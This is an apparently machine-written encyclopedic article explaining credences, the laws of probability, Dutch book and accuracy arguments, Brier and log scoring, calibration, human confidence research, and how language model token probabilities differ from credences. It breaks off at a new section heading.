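# Credences in human judgment and calibrated confidence in language models

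## What a credence is and what a language model computes

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, which philosophers and statisticians usually write as a number from 0 to 1. If a doctor examines a feverish, breathless patient and is 70% confident that the patient has pneumonia, her credence in that claim is 0.7. A claim, which philosophers call a "proposition", is anything that can be true or false, however someone words it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also compute numbers between 0 and 1, but these are probabilities of words, and a model computes many thousands of them for each word of output. Researchers have not settled how far these probabilities can serve the same purpose as the doctor's credence, which changes with the evidence and guides her treatment of the patient.

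Unlike the doctor's credence, a flat belief that the patient has pneumonia is all or nothing. In *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, a draft textbook chapter, Titelbaum describes a physicist who believes both that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brake every time she drives to work, but she would not bet it on fusion. After reading about new difficulties with reactor design, she still believes in fusion, but less firmly. A list of her flat beliefs would not show that she is more confident in the brakes than in fusion, or that her confidence in fusion has fallen.

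A credence is different from a feeling of certainty. Most drivers are almost certain that their brakes will work without feeling anything about it, and a gambler can feel sure that a horse will win but refuse to bet more than ten pounds on it.

A credence also differs from an objective chance. The doctor knows that the objective chance is now 1 or 0, because the patient either has pneumonia or does not. Her credence of 0.7 reflects the evidence she has seen so far. A colleague who has seen the chest X-ray may reasonably have a credence of 0.95.

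### The laws of probability

Suppose the doctor's credences are 0.7 in pneumonia, 0.2 in heart failure and 0.1 in "something else", and assume for simplicity that exactly one of these is right. Bayesians, the philosophers and statisticians who treat rational confidence as a kind of probability, mostly hold that such credences should obey three laws. In these laws, Cr(A) is the credence in a claim A, and Ω is the claim that at least one of the possibilities holds.

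- No credence is negative: Cr(A) ≥ 0.
- A claim that is true in every possibility gets full credence: Cr(Ω) = 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the two: Cr(A ∪ B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B).

These rules imply that Cr(not-A) = 1 − Cr(A), because exactly one of a claim and its denial is true. The doctor's credence that the patient has pneumonia is 0.7, so her credence that the patient does not must be 0.3. Her credence in bacterial pneumonia can be at most 0.7, because it and her credence in all other pneumonias add up to 0.7 and neither is negative. In general, a claim cannot have a higher credence than another claim it entails. People do break this rule. Titelbaum cites a journalist who predicted in 2014 that a Wu-Tang Clan album would come out and that it would be incredible, and who admitted to being surer of the second prediction, although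 the album could be incredible only if it came out.

The credence in X on the supposition that E is true is Cr(X | E) = Cr(X ∩ E) / Cr(E), where X ∩ E is the claim that both are true. Bayesians say that someone who learns E and nothing more should adopt this value as her new credence in X, a rule they call conditionalization. If a blood test rules out heart failure, the doctor lowers that credence from 0.2 to zero and divides the other two by 0.8, which raises pneumonia from 0.7 to 0.875 and "something else" from 0.1 to 0.125. Pneumonia remains seven times as likely as "something else" because the test did not distinguish between them.

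The best-known argument for obeying the laws of probability uses bets. *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. If credences set fair prices, this person will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person spends $105 to get $100 back, whatever happens. Bayesians call such a set of bets a Dutch Book. An obvious weakness of the argument is that it gives a practical reason, avoiding losses, for a rule about what to think. Some Bayesians therefore prefer an argument from accuracy, on which credences that break the laws are always further from the truth than some other set the person could have had.

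### What kind of thing a credence is

Philosophers agree far more about how to calculate with credences than about what they are.

One tradition understands credences in terms of choices. In its crudest form, a credence of 0.7 that a patient has pneumonia is a readiness to pay up to $70 for a ticket worth $100 if the patient has it. The Cambridge philosopher Ramsey, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 note, gave up his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility (the value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability). The statistician Leonard Savage gave the idea its classic form in 1954. He began with a person's preferences among acts and proved that, if those preferences meet certain consistency conditions, the person chooses as if maximising expected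 utility with one particular set of probabilities. On the strictest reading, these probabilities are just a compact description of a pattern of choice and need not correspond to anything in the head. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, doubts that the early writers on the subject went quite that far.

Bets make a poor definition, though, because a person can be very confident of a claim and still refuse to bet on it at any price. Some people hate the anxiety of gambling, and the doctor may think it obscene to bet on her patient. Savage's wider range of choices helps, but those choices can reflect fear as well as confidence. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics on the spot may be confident of pneumonia, or may only be very afraid of missing it. Savage's method can separate the two only on the assumption that an outcome is worth the same to a person whichever claim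 turns out to be true.

The natural alternative is that a credence is a real state of mind that explains the bets rather than consisting in them. Titelbaum holds this view and treats the number as a property of the attitude. The doctor has an attitude of strength 0.7 towards the claim that the patient has pneumonia, but she need not be thinking of the number. Clarke and Staffel (2022), in *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?*, debate how such a state relates to ordinary belief. Clarke holds that belief is a special case of credence, much as a circle is a special case of an ellipse.

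Lennertz defends the rival view that the number is part of a thought's content, so that having a credence of 0.7 in a claim is having a thought about how probable the claim is. This would explain why credences should obey the laws of probability, since a person who broke those laws would be thinking inconsistent things. The view also easily accommodates complex thoughts, such as that a package has probably arrived if the postman is more likely than not to be back from holiday.

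The standing difficulty is to say which probability the thought is about. It cannot be objective chance, as the patient's case shows, and it cannot be the thinker's own credence, because the account would then run in a circle. The best candidate is evidential probability, the degree to which the available evidence supports a claim. Against this, philosophers have put a peculiar case. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3. She also knows that a prime of that size can end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9. She has not done the sum, so her credence that the package has arrived is 0.5. Yet she does not believe that her evidence supports its arrival to degree 0.5. Her evidence settles the matter completely, and she knows that it does; she just cannot tell which way. (The last digits of the powers of 2 run 2, 4, 8, 6 and round again,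 so the prime ends in 1 and the package is there.)

Lennertz replies that Amy *accepts* that the probability is 50% without believing it. Accepting something in this sense means taking it as given for the purpose at hand, as when someone uses Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land while thinking the laws strictly false. He leaves open whether Amy's acceptance is itself a credence or only resembles one. The second option seems harder to defend, because Amy would bet, plan and phone her neighbour exactly as a person with a credence of 0.5 would, and it is odd to insist that she has none.

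The dispute matters for machines because the account a researcher accepts determines whether they would look for a consistent pattern of choices, an inner state that produces those choices, or a representation of how probable a claim is.

### Whether anyone has a credence of exactly 0.7

All of this assumes that credences are numbers. Loewer (1998) reports in *Probability theory and epistemology* that critics of the Bayesian approach say people have no precise degrees of belief. The objection has force because the laws, taken literally, require a credence exact to infinitely many decimal places and full credence in every logical truth, including those that nobody has yet worked out. Amy's credence of 0.5 in a piece of arithmetic violates the second requirement.

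Numbers can describe a person's confidence if it has enough structure, even if people "don't have numbers in their heads." Titelbaum answers that objection by pointing out that physicists measure the temperature of a gas although its molecules have no numbers attached to them. Confidence sometimes clearly has enough structure. Titelbaum imagines a job candidate who has one offer and hopes for a better one from another university. A friend there tells him that there are two finalists and that she is more confident in his chances than in his rival's. He will want to know how much more, because a 51–49 split is no reason to turn down the offer he has. In other cases, numbers would be too precise. The Beatles were better than the Monkees, but not by any particular amount. Similarly, a voter may be more confident that her party will lose than that it will win, without the difference having an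 exact size.

Many Bayesians have partly conceded this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes weaker forms of the theory, in which a person may have an imprecise credence in some claims, or none. Others defend the exact laws as an ideal worth approaching, or as a simplification like those in any science. The doctor's "70%" only needs to mean something like "between 65% and 75%". That range still distinguishes her from a colleague who is 95% confident, and the difference may well change the treatment.

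### How a language model works

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token on a fixed list, the probability that it comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and the list often contains 100,000 or more. The text passes through a neural network, a very long series of calculations that uses billions of adjustable numbers, and the network outputs one score for each token.

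The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Every exponential is positive and the division makes them sum to 1, so the result obeys the laws of probability automatically.

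Suppose the text so far is "The patient most likely has", and pretend that the list has only four tokens. With invented scores, the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Next token | Score | Probability | With temperature 0.5 | With temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | 3.0 | 0.667 | 0.874 | 0.473 |
| a | 2.0 | 0.245 | 0.118 | 0.287 |
| heart | 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.006 | 0.135 |
| asthma | 0.0 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.105 |

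Temperature is a setting outside the network. The software divides every score by it before applying softmax, so lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly.

A separate, much simpler step then uses the network's probabilities to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which here is "pneumonia". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a thousand runs at temperature 1 would produce "pneumonia" about 667 times and "a" about 245 times. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

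A language model computes a probability for every possible next token at each position. The operator of the software then decides whether to output only the most probable one. People often merge these two steps when they say that a model picks the most likely next word. Outputting only the top token discards the probabilities, so "pneumonia" looks the same on the screen whether its probability was 0.667 or 0.999. A doctor who writes one word in the diagnosis box of a form likewise leaves out how probable the diagnosis is.

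The scores come from training. Developers run the network over an enormous collection of text and, at each position, compare its distribution with the token that actually comes next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. In the example, the penalty is about 0.4 if the next word is "pneumonia" and about 3.4 if it is "asthma". The training procedure then adjusts the network's numbers in small steps to reduce the penalties. A model trained only this way is a base model, and its probabilities estimate how a given kind of text continues.

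Given a question, a base model may continue with five more questions, because the text it learned from includes exam papers. Post-training makes it into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, people or automatic checks grade them, and the procedure raises the probability of the tokens in answers that received high grades. The network still ends in a softmax, and the numbers still sum to 1, but they are now closer to the assistant's own tendencies to produce one word or another, and no longer estimate how existing text continues.

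In both kinds of model, the probability that a word comes next is not yet a credence that a claim is true. The 0.667 in the table is the probability of the word "pneumonia". An answer that starts with the token "a" might continue as "a lung infection" or "a case of pneumonia", so some of the support for the same diagnosis is in another row. Words can also be likely for reasons unrelated to truth. After "Humans use only ten percent of their", a good base model should put nearly all its probability on "brain" or "brains", because the sentence nearly always ends that way, even though the claim is false. The laws of probability also don't carry over from words to claims, because softmax enforces them for only one text at a time. A model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.7 when asked whether the patient has pneumonia, and 0.5 when asked whether the patient is free of it. Each distribution sums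 to 1, but the probabilities of the two opposite claims sum to 1.2, so someone who used them as credences would pay $120 for two tickets of which exactly one pays $100.

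## How confidence is scored and how well people do

Someone who gives 0.7 to the claim that a patient has pneumonia and 0.5 to the claim that he doesn't is incoherent, whatever an X-ray shows, because the two credences add up to more than 1 and so break the laws of probability. A doctor who gives 0.9 and 0.1 is coherent, but her credences are inaccurate if only one in five of the patients she gives them to turns out to have pneumonia. Philosophers have mostly studied incoherence, while psychologists and weather forecasters have mostly studied inaccuracy.

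### Two arguments for coherence

Besides overpricing a claim and its denial, a person can also be exposed to a Dutch book by giving a claim more credence than something it implies. Suppose a doctor's credence that her patient has pneumonia is 0.6, and her credence that he has bacterial pneumonia is 0.7. The second credence should not exceed the first, because every case of bacterial pneumonia is a case of pneumonia. A bookmaker sells her, for $70, a ticket that pays her $100 if the patient has bacterial pneumonia. He then buys from her, for $60, a ticket that pays him $100 if the patient has pneumonia of any kind. Both prices are fair according to her credences, but she loses money whatever the patient has.

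| The patient has | She collects | She pays out | Result, with the $10 she is down on the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| bacterial pneumonia | $100 | $100 | −$10 |
| another pneumonia | $0 | $100 | −$110 |
| no pneumonia | $0 | $0 | −$10 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the Dutch book idea to Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability". Ramsey mentioned it only in passing, and philosophers still argue about what he meant to show and whether anyone can turn it into a sound argument.

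Critics usually object that the doctor need not lose any money. Her credences determine what each ticket is worth to her by itself, but she can foresee the bookmaker's plan and refuse the second deal. Defenders answer that the loss only reveals a fault, which is that she values a ticket on bacterial pneumonia more than one that pays in all the same cases and in others. Her valuations are inconsistent, but the inconsistency concerns only what she would pay.

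*A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) therefore judges a set of credences by its distance from the truth instead of by bets, counting each true claim as 1 and each false one as 0. One way to measure this distance is to square each error and add the results. For the person with a credence of 0.7 that the patient has pneumonia and 0.5 that he does not, the errors are 0.3 and 0.5 if he has it, and the total is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. If he does not, the errors are 0.7 and 0.5, and the total is 0.74. Lowering each credence by 0.1 gives the coherent pair 0.6 and 0.4, and the totals fall to 0.32 and 0.72. The coherent pair is closer to the truth in both cases, and the person can work this out without knowing anything about the patient.

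Plotting the two credences as a point on a graph shows why this works. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line between the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and for any point off that line, some point on it is closer to both ends. Joyce argues that the same holds for larger sets of claims, and for every measure of distance that satisfies six axioms.

The argument then depends on how error is measured. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, finds two of the six axioms implausible and shows that the argument fails without them. If the errors are added without squaring, the pair 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.8 or 1.2 depending on the patient, and so does the pair 0.6 and 0.4, so the coherent pair does no better. With three diagnoses, exactly one of them right, incoherent credences can even have a smaller total error. A doctor who divides her credence equally has errors of 2/3, 1/3 and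 1/3, which add up to 4/3. A doctor who gives all three diagnoses a credence of zero has a total error of only 1, although she is certain that all three are wrong when one must be right.

However, the unsquared measure gives people with moderate credences a reason to become certain without new evidence, which is a good reason to reject it. A doctor with a credence of 0.7 in pneumonia expects an error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 on that claim. If she moved to a credence of 1, she would expect an error of 0.3, so by her own reckoning she would get closer to the truth by becoming certain. *Probabilistic Coherence and Proper Scoring Rules* (Predd et al., 2009) proves that incoherent credences lose to coherent ones on every continuous measure that adds up errors claim by claim and is free of this defect. A critic can object that the proof assumes 0.7 is a reasonable credence to have, which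 is close to what the argument was meant to establish, though this seems a small thing to grant.

### Scoring a forecast

Credences can be coherent and still be badly wrong, as when someone is 99% confident that the moon is made of cheese and 1% confident that it is not. To find out whether a person's credences are any good, we have to compare them with what turns out to be true.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most widely used way of doing this in 1950. If a forecaster reports a probability r, and x is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false, her Brier score is

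(r − x)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles all these numbers, so forecasts that score 0.4 in one publication can score 0.2 in another.

The log score is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, the same penalty that developers use to train language models on the next token. It has no upper limit. A person who gives 99% to a false claim has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6 (with natural logarithms), and one who gives it 99.9% scores 0.998 and 6.9. The second person's Brier score is only about 2% higher, while their log score is about 50% higher. Anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite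 log score, which is reasonable if the outcomes are recorded reliably but a problem if they may contain errors.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a person gets the best score she can expect by reporting her actual credence. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let p be her credence in the claim and r what she reports. With probability p the claim is true and she loses (1 − r)², and with probability 1 − p it is false and she loses r². Her expected loss is

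p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= p − 2pr + r²
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Nothing she reports can change p(1 − p). The other term is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when r = p. The last line also gives the price of misreporting, which is the square of the distance between the report and the credence. The algebra is the same if p is a known objective chance, such as that of a biased coin. For a chance of 0.7 the expected losses are these:

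| Report | Brier score | Log score | Unsquared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

If an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier score, because both are 0.2 away from the chance. If the score were the unsquared error, the best report would be 1, so a forecaster graded this way would learn to exaggerate. Anyone who uses a score as an incentive, including developers who use one as a training reward, therefore has reason to care whether the scoring rule is proper, meaning that honest reports minimize expected loss. But a proper rule only guarantees honesty from people who want the lowest expected loss. In a contest with one prize for the best score, a mid-ranked forecaster may do better by exaggerating and hoping to be lucky.

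### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can do badly because her confidence is too high or too low, or because she cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones. These are separate problems, and a single score cannot show which of them she has.

Calibration concerns the level. Researchers usually measure it by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

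ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose someone answers 100 quiz questions. She is 90% confident in 60 of her answers, and 48 of those (80%) are right. She is 60% confident in the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The figure depends on how the researcher draws the groups, and it can flatter. If half the answers in a group deserve 20 points less confidence than they got and the other half deserve 20 points more, the group as a whole looks perfect.

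Discrimination is the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. The quiz-taker's AUROC is only 0.59 because she gave 90% confidence to nearly half of her wrong answers.

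Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If it rains in a town on 60 days out of 200, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts never help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A better forecaster, also perfectly calibrated, says 90% on 50 of the days, and it rains on 45 of them. On the other 150 days she says 10%, and it rains on 15.

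| Forecaster | Calibration error | AUROC | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| always says 30% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| says 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.86 | 0.09 |

Both forecasters have the same calibration error. Their AUROCs differ, but AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the better forecaster divided all her numbers by ten and said 9% and 1%, her AUROC would still be 0.86.

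The Brier score responds to both. Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed in 1973 that the average score splits exactly into three parts. If b is the base rate, r_k is a probability that the forecaster uses and o_k is the share of times the event followed, then

average Brier score = b(1 − b) − Σ (n_k / N)(o_k − b)² + Σ (n_k / N)(r_k − o_k)²

The base rate sets the starting value, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster lowers this score by separating days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely, which subtracts 0.12 for the better forecaster and nothing for the lazy one. The last term adds a penalty for poor calibration, which is zero for both. A Brier score is therefore hard to judge without the base rate. A score of 0.09 is excellent for this town's rain, but in a desert where it rains on one day in a hundred, a forecaster could get 0.01 by always saying 1%.

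### How well people do

Most of the early evidence comes from quizzes. A typical question was whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and people picked an answer and then gave a probability between 50% and 100% that they were right. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982) reviewed two decades of such studies in *Calibration of Probabilities* and found that overconfidence was the most common result. In experiments that Fischhoff and Lichtenstein ran with Paul Slovic, people gave odds instead of percentages. Answers given odds of 100 to 1 should have been right about 99% of the time, but only about 73% were. Many participants were willing to bet money on their odds.

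People did worse when they gave ranges. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked participants for ranges that had a 98% chance of containing an unknown quantity, the true value fell outside about 40% of the time. After participants saw their results and tried again, this fell to about 20%.

Overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to judge whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. People got about 53% right, hardly better than guessing, but their average confidence was about 68%. On questions that people answer correctly more than about 80% of the time, they tend to be underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect.

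Some of this overconfidence comes from how researchers choose and sort the questions. Quiz writers like questions with surprising answers, such as pairs of cities where the more famous one is smaller. A person who relies on fame will do badly on these, although fame is a good guide in general. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, drew pairs of German cities at random and asked which had more inhabitants. Confidence and accuracy were both about 71%, while on a set of ordinary quiz questions the same people were overconfident by about 14 points. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed that random error in the reports has a similar effect. If people's stated confidence varies randomly around what they really think, the answers with the very highest confidence will include many where the error was upwards, and these will look overconfident. The scale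 used with the drawings could also have contributed, because it began at 50% and a person who was purely guessing could only err upwards.

These criticisms make it doubtful that people have a general bias towards overconfidence across tasks, but they don't explain every case of overconfidence. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) studied nine doctors who saw 1,531 patients with a cough and recorded the probability of pneumonia before seeing a chest X-ray. Only about one in five of the patients given a probability near 90% had pneumonia, and nobody had selected these patients to be tricky. The doctors may have given higher numbers partly out of caution, because missing a case is dangerous, but a colleague who took "90%" at face value would still have been badly misled.

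Weather forecasters do far better. The US National Weather Service has published probabilities of rain since 1965, and Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, compared thousands of these forecasts with the weather that followed. The Chicago office's forecasts from the mid-1970s matched how often it rained very closely across almost the whole scale. When the forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time.

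Weather forecasters had almost ideal conditions for learning to calibrate their confidence. They make the same kind of judgment every working day, "rain" means a measurable amount in the gauge during a fixed period, and they learn the outcome within a day or so. The Weather Service also kept records and scored its forecasts, and forecasters could start from the output of a statistical model. Doctors usually learn outcomes one patient at a time, often late or never, and people rarely tally what happened to all the patients for whom a doctor gave a probability of 90%.

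Such skill is harder to establish for events that do not repeat. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a series of forecasting tournaments on world politics, with questions such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a given date. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without a short training in probability. The training taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened in the past. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that training and teamwork each improved accuracy, and that putting the best 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", together in their own teams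 also improved it.

Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that training improved Brier scores by between 6% and 11% in each of four years. The result is unusually trustworthy because volunteers were randomly assigned to the training. If the untrained volunteers had averaged 0.20, the trained ones would have averaged between 0.178 and 0.188. The gain is modest, but the training took less than an hour and researchers could still measure its effect months later, which is rare for such short instruction.

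The volunteers had good feedback, though it came slowly. Every question had a deadline and a rule for settling it, and when it closed the forecasters saw their Brier scores and their place on a leaderboard. They could also revise a forecast as often as they liked while the question was open. Nothing in these results shows that a superforecaster would be well calibrated on questions that take thirty years to settle, where there is no such record to learn from. (Language models now enter forecasting contests of the same kind.)

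### Whether confidence is the probability of being right

All these methods score a person's confidence as an estimate of the probability of being right, but the feeling of confidence may not work that way. In *Confidence and certainty*, Pouget, Drugowitsch and Kepecs (2016) propose that scientists reserve the word "confidence" for the probability that a choice or claim is correct given the evidence, because people need this probability for many later decisions. Someone who has just made a choice and must decide how much to stake on it, or how long to wait for its reward, only needs the probability that she chose correctly, not the probabilities of all the options she rejected.

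This is true by definition, but it could be false as a description of what people report when an experimenter asks how confident they are. Researchers can test that description precisely in vision experiments, because they know the statistics of what they put on the screen.

Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, showed eleven people tilted shapes for a twentieth of a second each. In one task the shapes came from two categories, with average tilts of 4° to the left and 4° to the right and a standard deviation of 5° in each. People named the category and rated their confidence from "very low" to "very high" with a single button press. Adler and Ma also varied how clear the shapes were, and the probability of being right depends on both clarity and tilt. Suppose a shape looks to be tilted 5° to the right. If the visual noise has a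 standard deviation of 2°, the probability that the shape belongs to the right-hand category is about 0.80. If the noise is 10°, the probability is only about 0.58. In a harder task both categories centred on the horizontal, one with a spread of 3° and the other with a spread of 12°, so the best choice of category also depended on the noise.

Each person completed 4,320 test trials, and Adler and Ma compared 75 models by how well they predicted trials left out of the fitting, on a scale where a lead of 5 counts as very strong evidence. The Bayesian model beat one in which people ignore visual noise by 2,265, so people clearly take account of how well they can see. But two simple rules of thumb beat an improved version of the Bayesian model by 1,398 and 1,167. Under these rules, a person shifts the cut-offs between the confidence buttons along a straight line or a simple curve as the image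 gets less clear, without working out a probability. Adler and Ma also allowed for people who reason like Bayesians from false assumptions, first about the spread of the categories and then about their own visual noise. This reduced the rules' lead to 768 and 362.

Adler and Ma did not ask participants in this experiment for percentages or use a scoring rule, because these would have trained people in one particular idea of confidence. The result therefore concerns what people naturally mean by "somewhat high". They might use a different rule of thumb if asked for a percentage and paid by the Brier score.

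Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, tested the Bayesian account with choices between left and right, a simpler task than sorting brief, blurry images into two overlapping categories. They reasoned that a Bayesian who knows how hard a trial is will need stronger sensory evidence to reach the same confidence when the task is hard, while someone who judges only by the strength of the evidence will use the same cut-off throughout. In their worked example, a confidence rating based on a fixed cut-off corresponds to odds of being right of 1.6 to 1 (62%) in a hard condition and 7.4 to 1 (88%) in an easy one.

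People came much closer to keeping the cut-off fixed in terms of evidence than in terms of odds. In data from twenty people with 2,800 trials each, the cut-offs differed between hard and easy trials by an average of 0.09 in terms of evidence and 0.44 in terms of odds, where 0 means no change. The pattern remained when the experimenters announced the difficulty of each trial, and when they kept it constant for 120 trials in a row. Keeping the cut-off fixed in terms of evidence would also produce a hard-easy effect in tasks without quiz questions, since a person who is equally confident in answers with a 62% and an 88% chance of being right will be too confident on hard trials or not confident enough on easy ones.

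Adler and Ma's fixed-cut-off model did very badly, which seems to conflict with this finding mostly because the two studies used different units. Adler and Ma fixed the cut-off in degrees of tilt, while Xue and colleagues measured evidence relative to the noise. A cut-off that stays the same relative to the noise moves outwards in degrees as the noise grows, which is close to Adler and Ma's straight-line rule.

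With more than two options, people's confidence departs from the Bayesian account. Suppose a doctor gives pneumonia a probability of 0.5 in two patients. In the first, the alternatives are heart failure at 0.45 and asthma at 0.05, and in the second they are 0.25 each. A diagnosis of pneumonia is equally likely to be right for both patients, but most people would probably feel less sure about the first, because heart failure is almost as likely as pneumonia. Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, tested this by showing participants three clouds of coloured dots, described as groups of people seen from above, and asking which group a black dot belonged to.

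Confidence followed the gap in probability between the two most probable groups better than it followed the probability of the chosen one. The gap model led by 391 points on AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, in the first experiment, with thirteen people, and by 541 in the second, with eleven. Li and Ma suggest that people may be reporting how likely they are to have made the best available choice. This differs from the probability that the choice is correct, but it is sensible to track, because someone who knows that her calculations are noisy has good reason to worry about a close second. Unlike Adler and Ma, Li and Ma found that rules of thumb did no better than a model that computes probabilities, perhaps because their dots stayed on the screen at full contrast for as long as people wanted.

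*Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to eight options. Sixty people identified noisy handwritten digits from 1 to 8, and the researchers estimated the evidence for each digit with a neural network that imitates human visual decisions. The gap between the top two digits again fitted people's confidence best, this time measured in raw evidence. The probability of the chosen digit fitted worst of the seven strategies, an average of 81 AIC points behind the best. Softmax confidence, the usual measure for neural networks, was 70 points behind.

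The Bayesian strategy may have come last partly because of how it was modelled. Li and Ma point out that the chosen option's lead over the *average* of the others is equivalent to its probability, since the probabilities must sum to 1. In the digit study, a strategy based on that lead came second, far ahead of the Bayesian one. The two strategies should fit equally well if they start from the same probabilities, so the difference in fit presumably comes from how the researchers computed those probabilities.

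Defenders of a broadly Bayesian view can say that people try to estimate the probability that they are right but do not know enough to do so accurately. Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, studied monkeys that could bet on their own judgments of moving dots, and reproduced the hard-easy effect with a Bayesian model that had incomplete knowledge of the task. Le Denmat, Verguts and Desender (2024), in *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, argue that nobody could learn the true probability of being right separately for every combination of evidence and response time. Their model uses a simpler approximation with two settings, one for how reliable a person takes the evidence to be and one for general over- or underconfidence. This is plausible, but it gives up much of the original claim, because if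 the approximation can be crude enough, almost any confidence that rises with accuracy will count as roughly Bayesian.

*Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* also finds that a miscalibrated Bayesian model fits best, and suggests that people may learn to report well-calibrated confidence if they are told the outcome of every trial. Li and Ma told the eleven people in their third experiment the right answer after each trial. The gap model still fit best, by 100 points, and the margin was smaller because of where the dots fell on the screen. But those people had only one hour of feedback, far less than the years of it a weather forecaster gets.

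## How confidence guides what people learn

Confidence should affect how far people change their minds when they get new evidence. One wet day should hardly change a weather forecast based on ten years of records, but it should change a newcomer's guess a good deal. Confidence also influences whether people look for new evidence, since someone who feels sure of an answer has little reason to check it.

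### Bayes' rule

To conditionalize on a shadow in a chest X-ray, a doctor needs her credence in pneumonia on the supposition of a shadow. She is more likely to know the reverse, which is how often a shadow appears in patients who have pneumonia and in patients who don't. Bayes' rule gets her from one to the other. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E)

Suppose her credence in pneumonia is 0.7, and that X-rays show a shadow in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it (both figures are invented). Her credence that a shadow will appear is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If one appears, her credence in pneumonia rises to 0.56 / 0.62 = 0.90. If the X-ray is clear, her credence in pneumonia falls to 0.14 / 0.38 = 0.37.

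The arithmetic is easier with odds. Her odds start at 7 to 3, and a shadow is four times as likely with pneumonia as without, so her new odds are 28 to 3, which is again 0.90. A colleague who starts at 0.2, or 1 to 4, also multiplies by 4 and ends at even odds. The X-ray is equally strong evidence for both doctors, even though their credences differ before and after seeing it.

She also cannot expect the X-ray to raise or lower her credence on average. The two possible new credences, weighted by how likely each result is, average 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37 = 0.70, the same as her starting credence.

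### The level of a credence and its firmness

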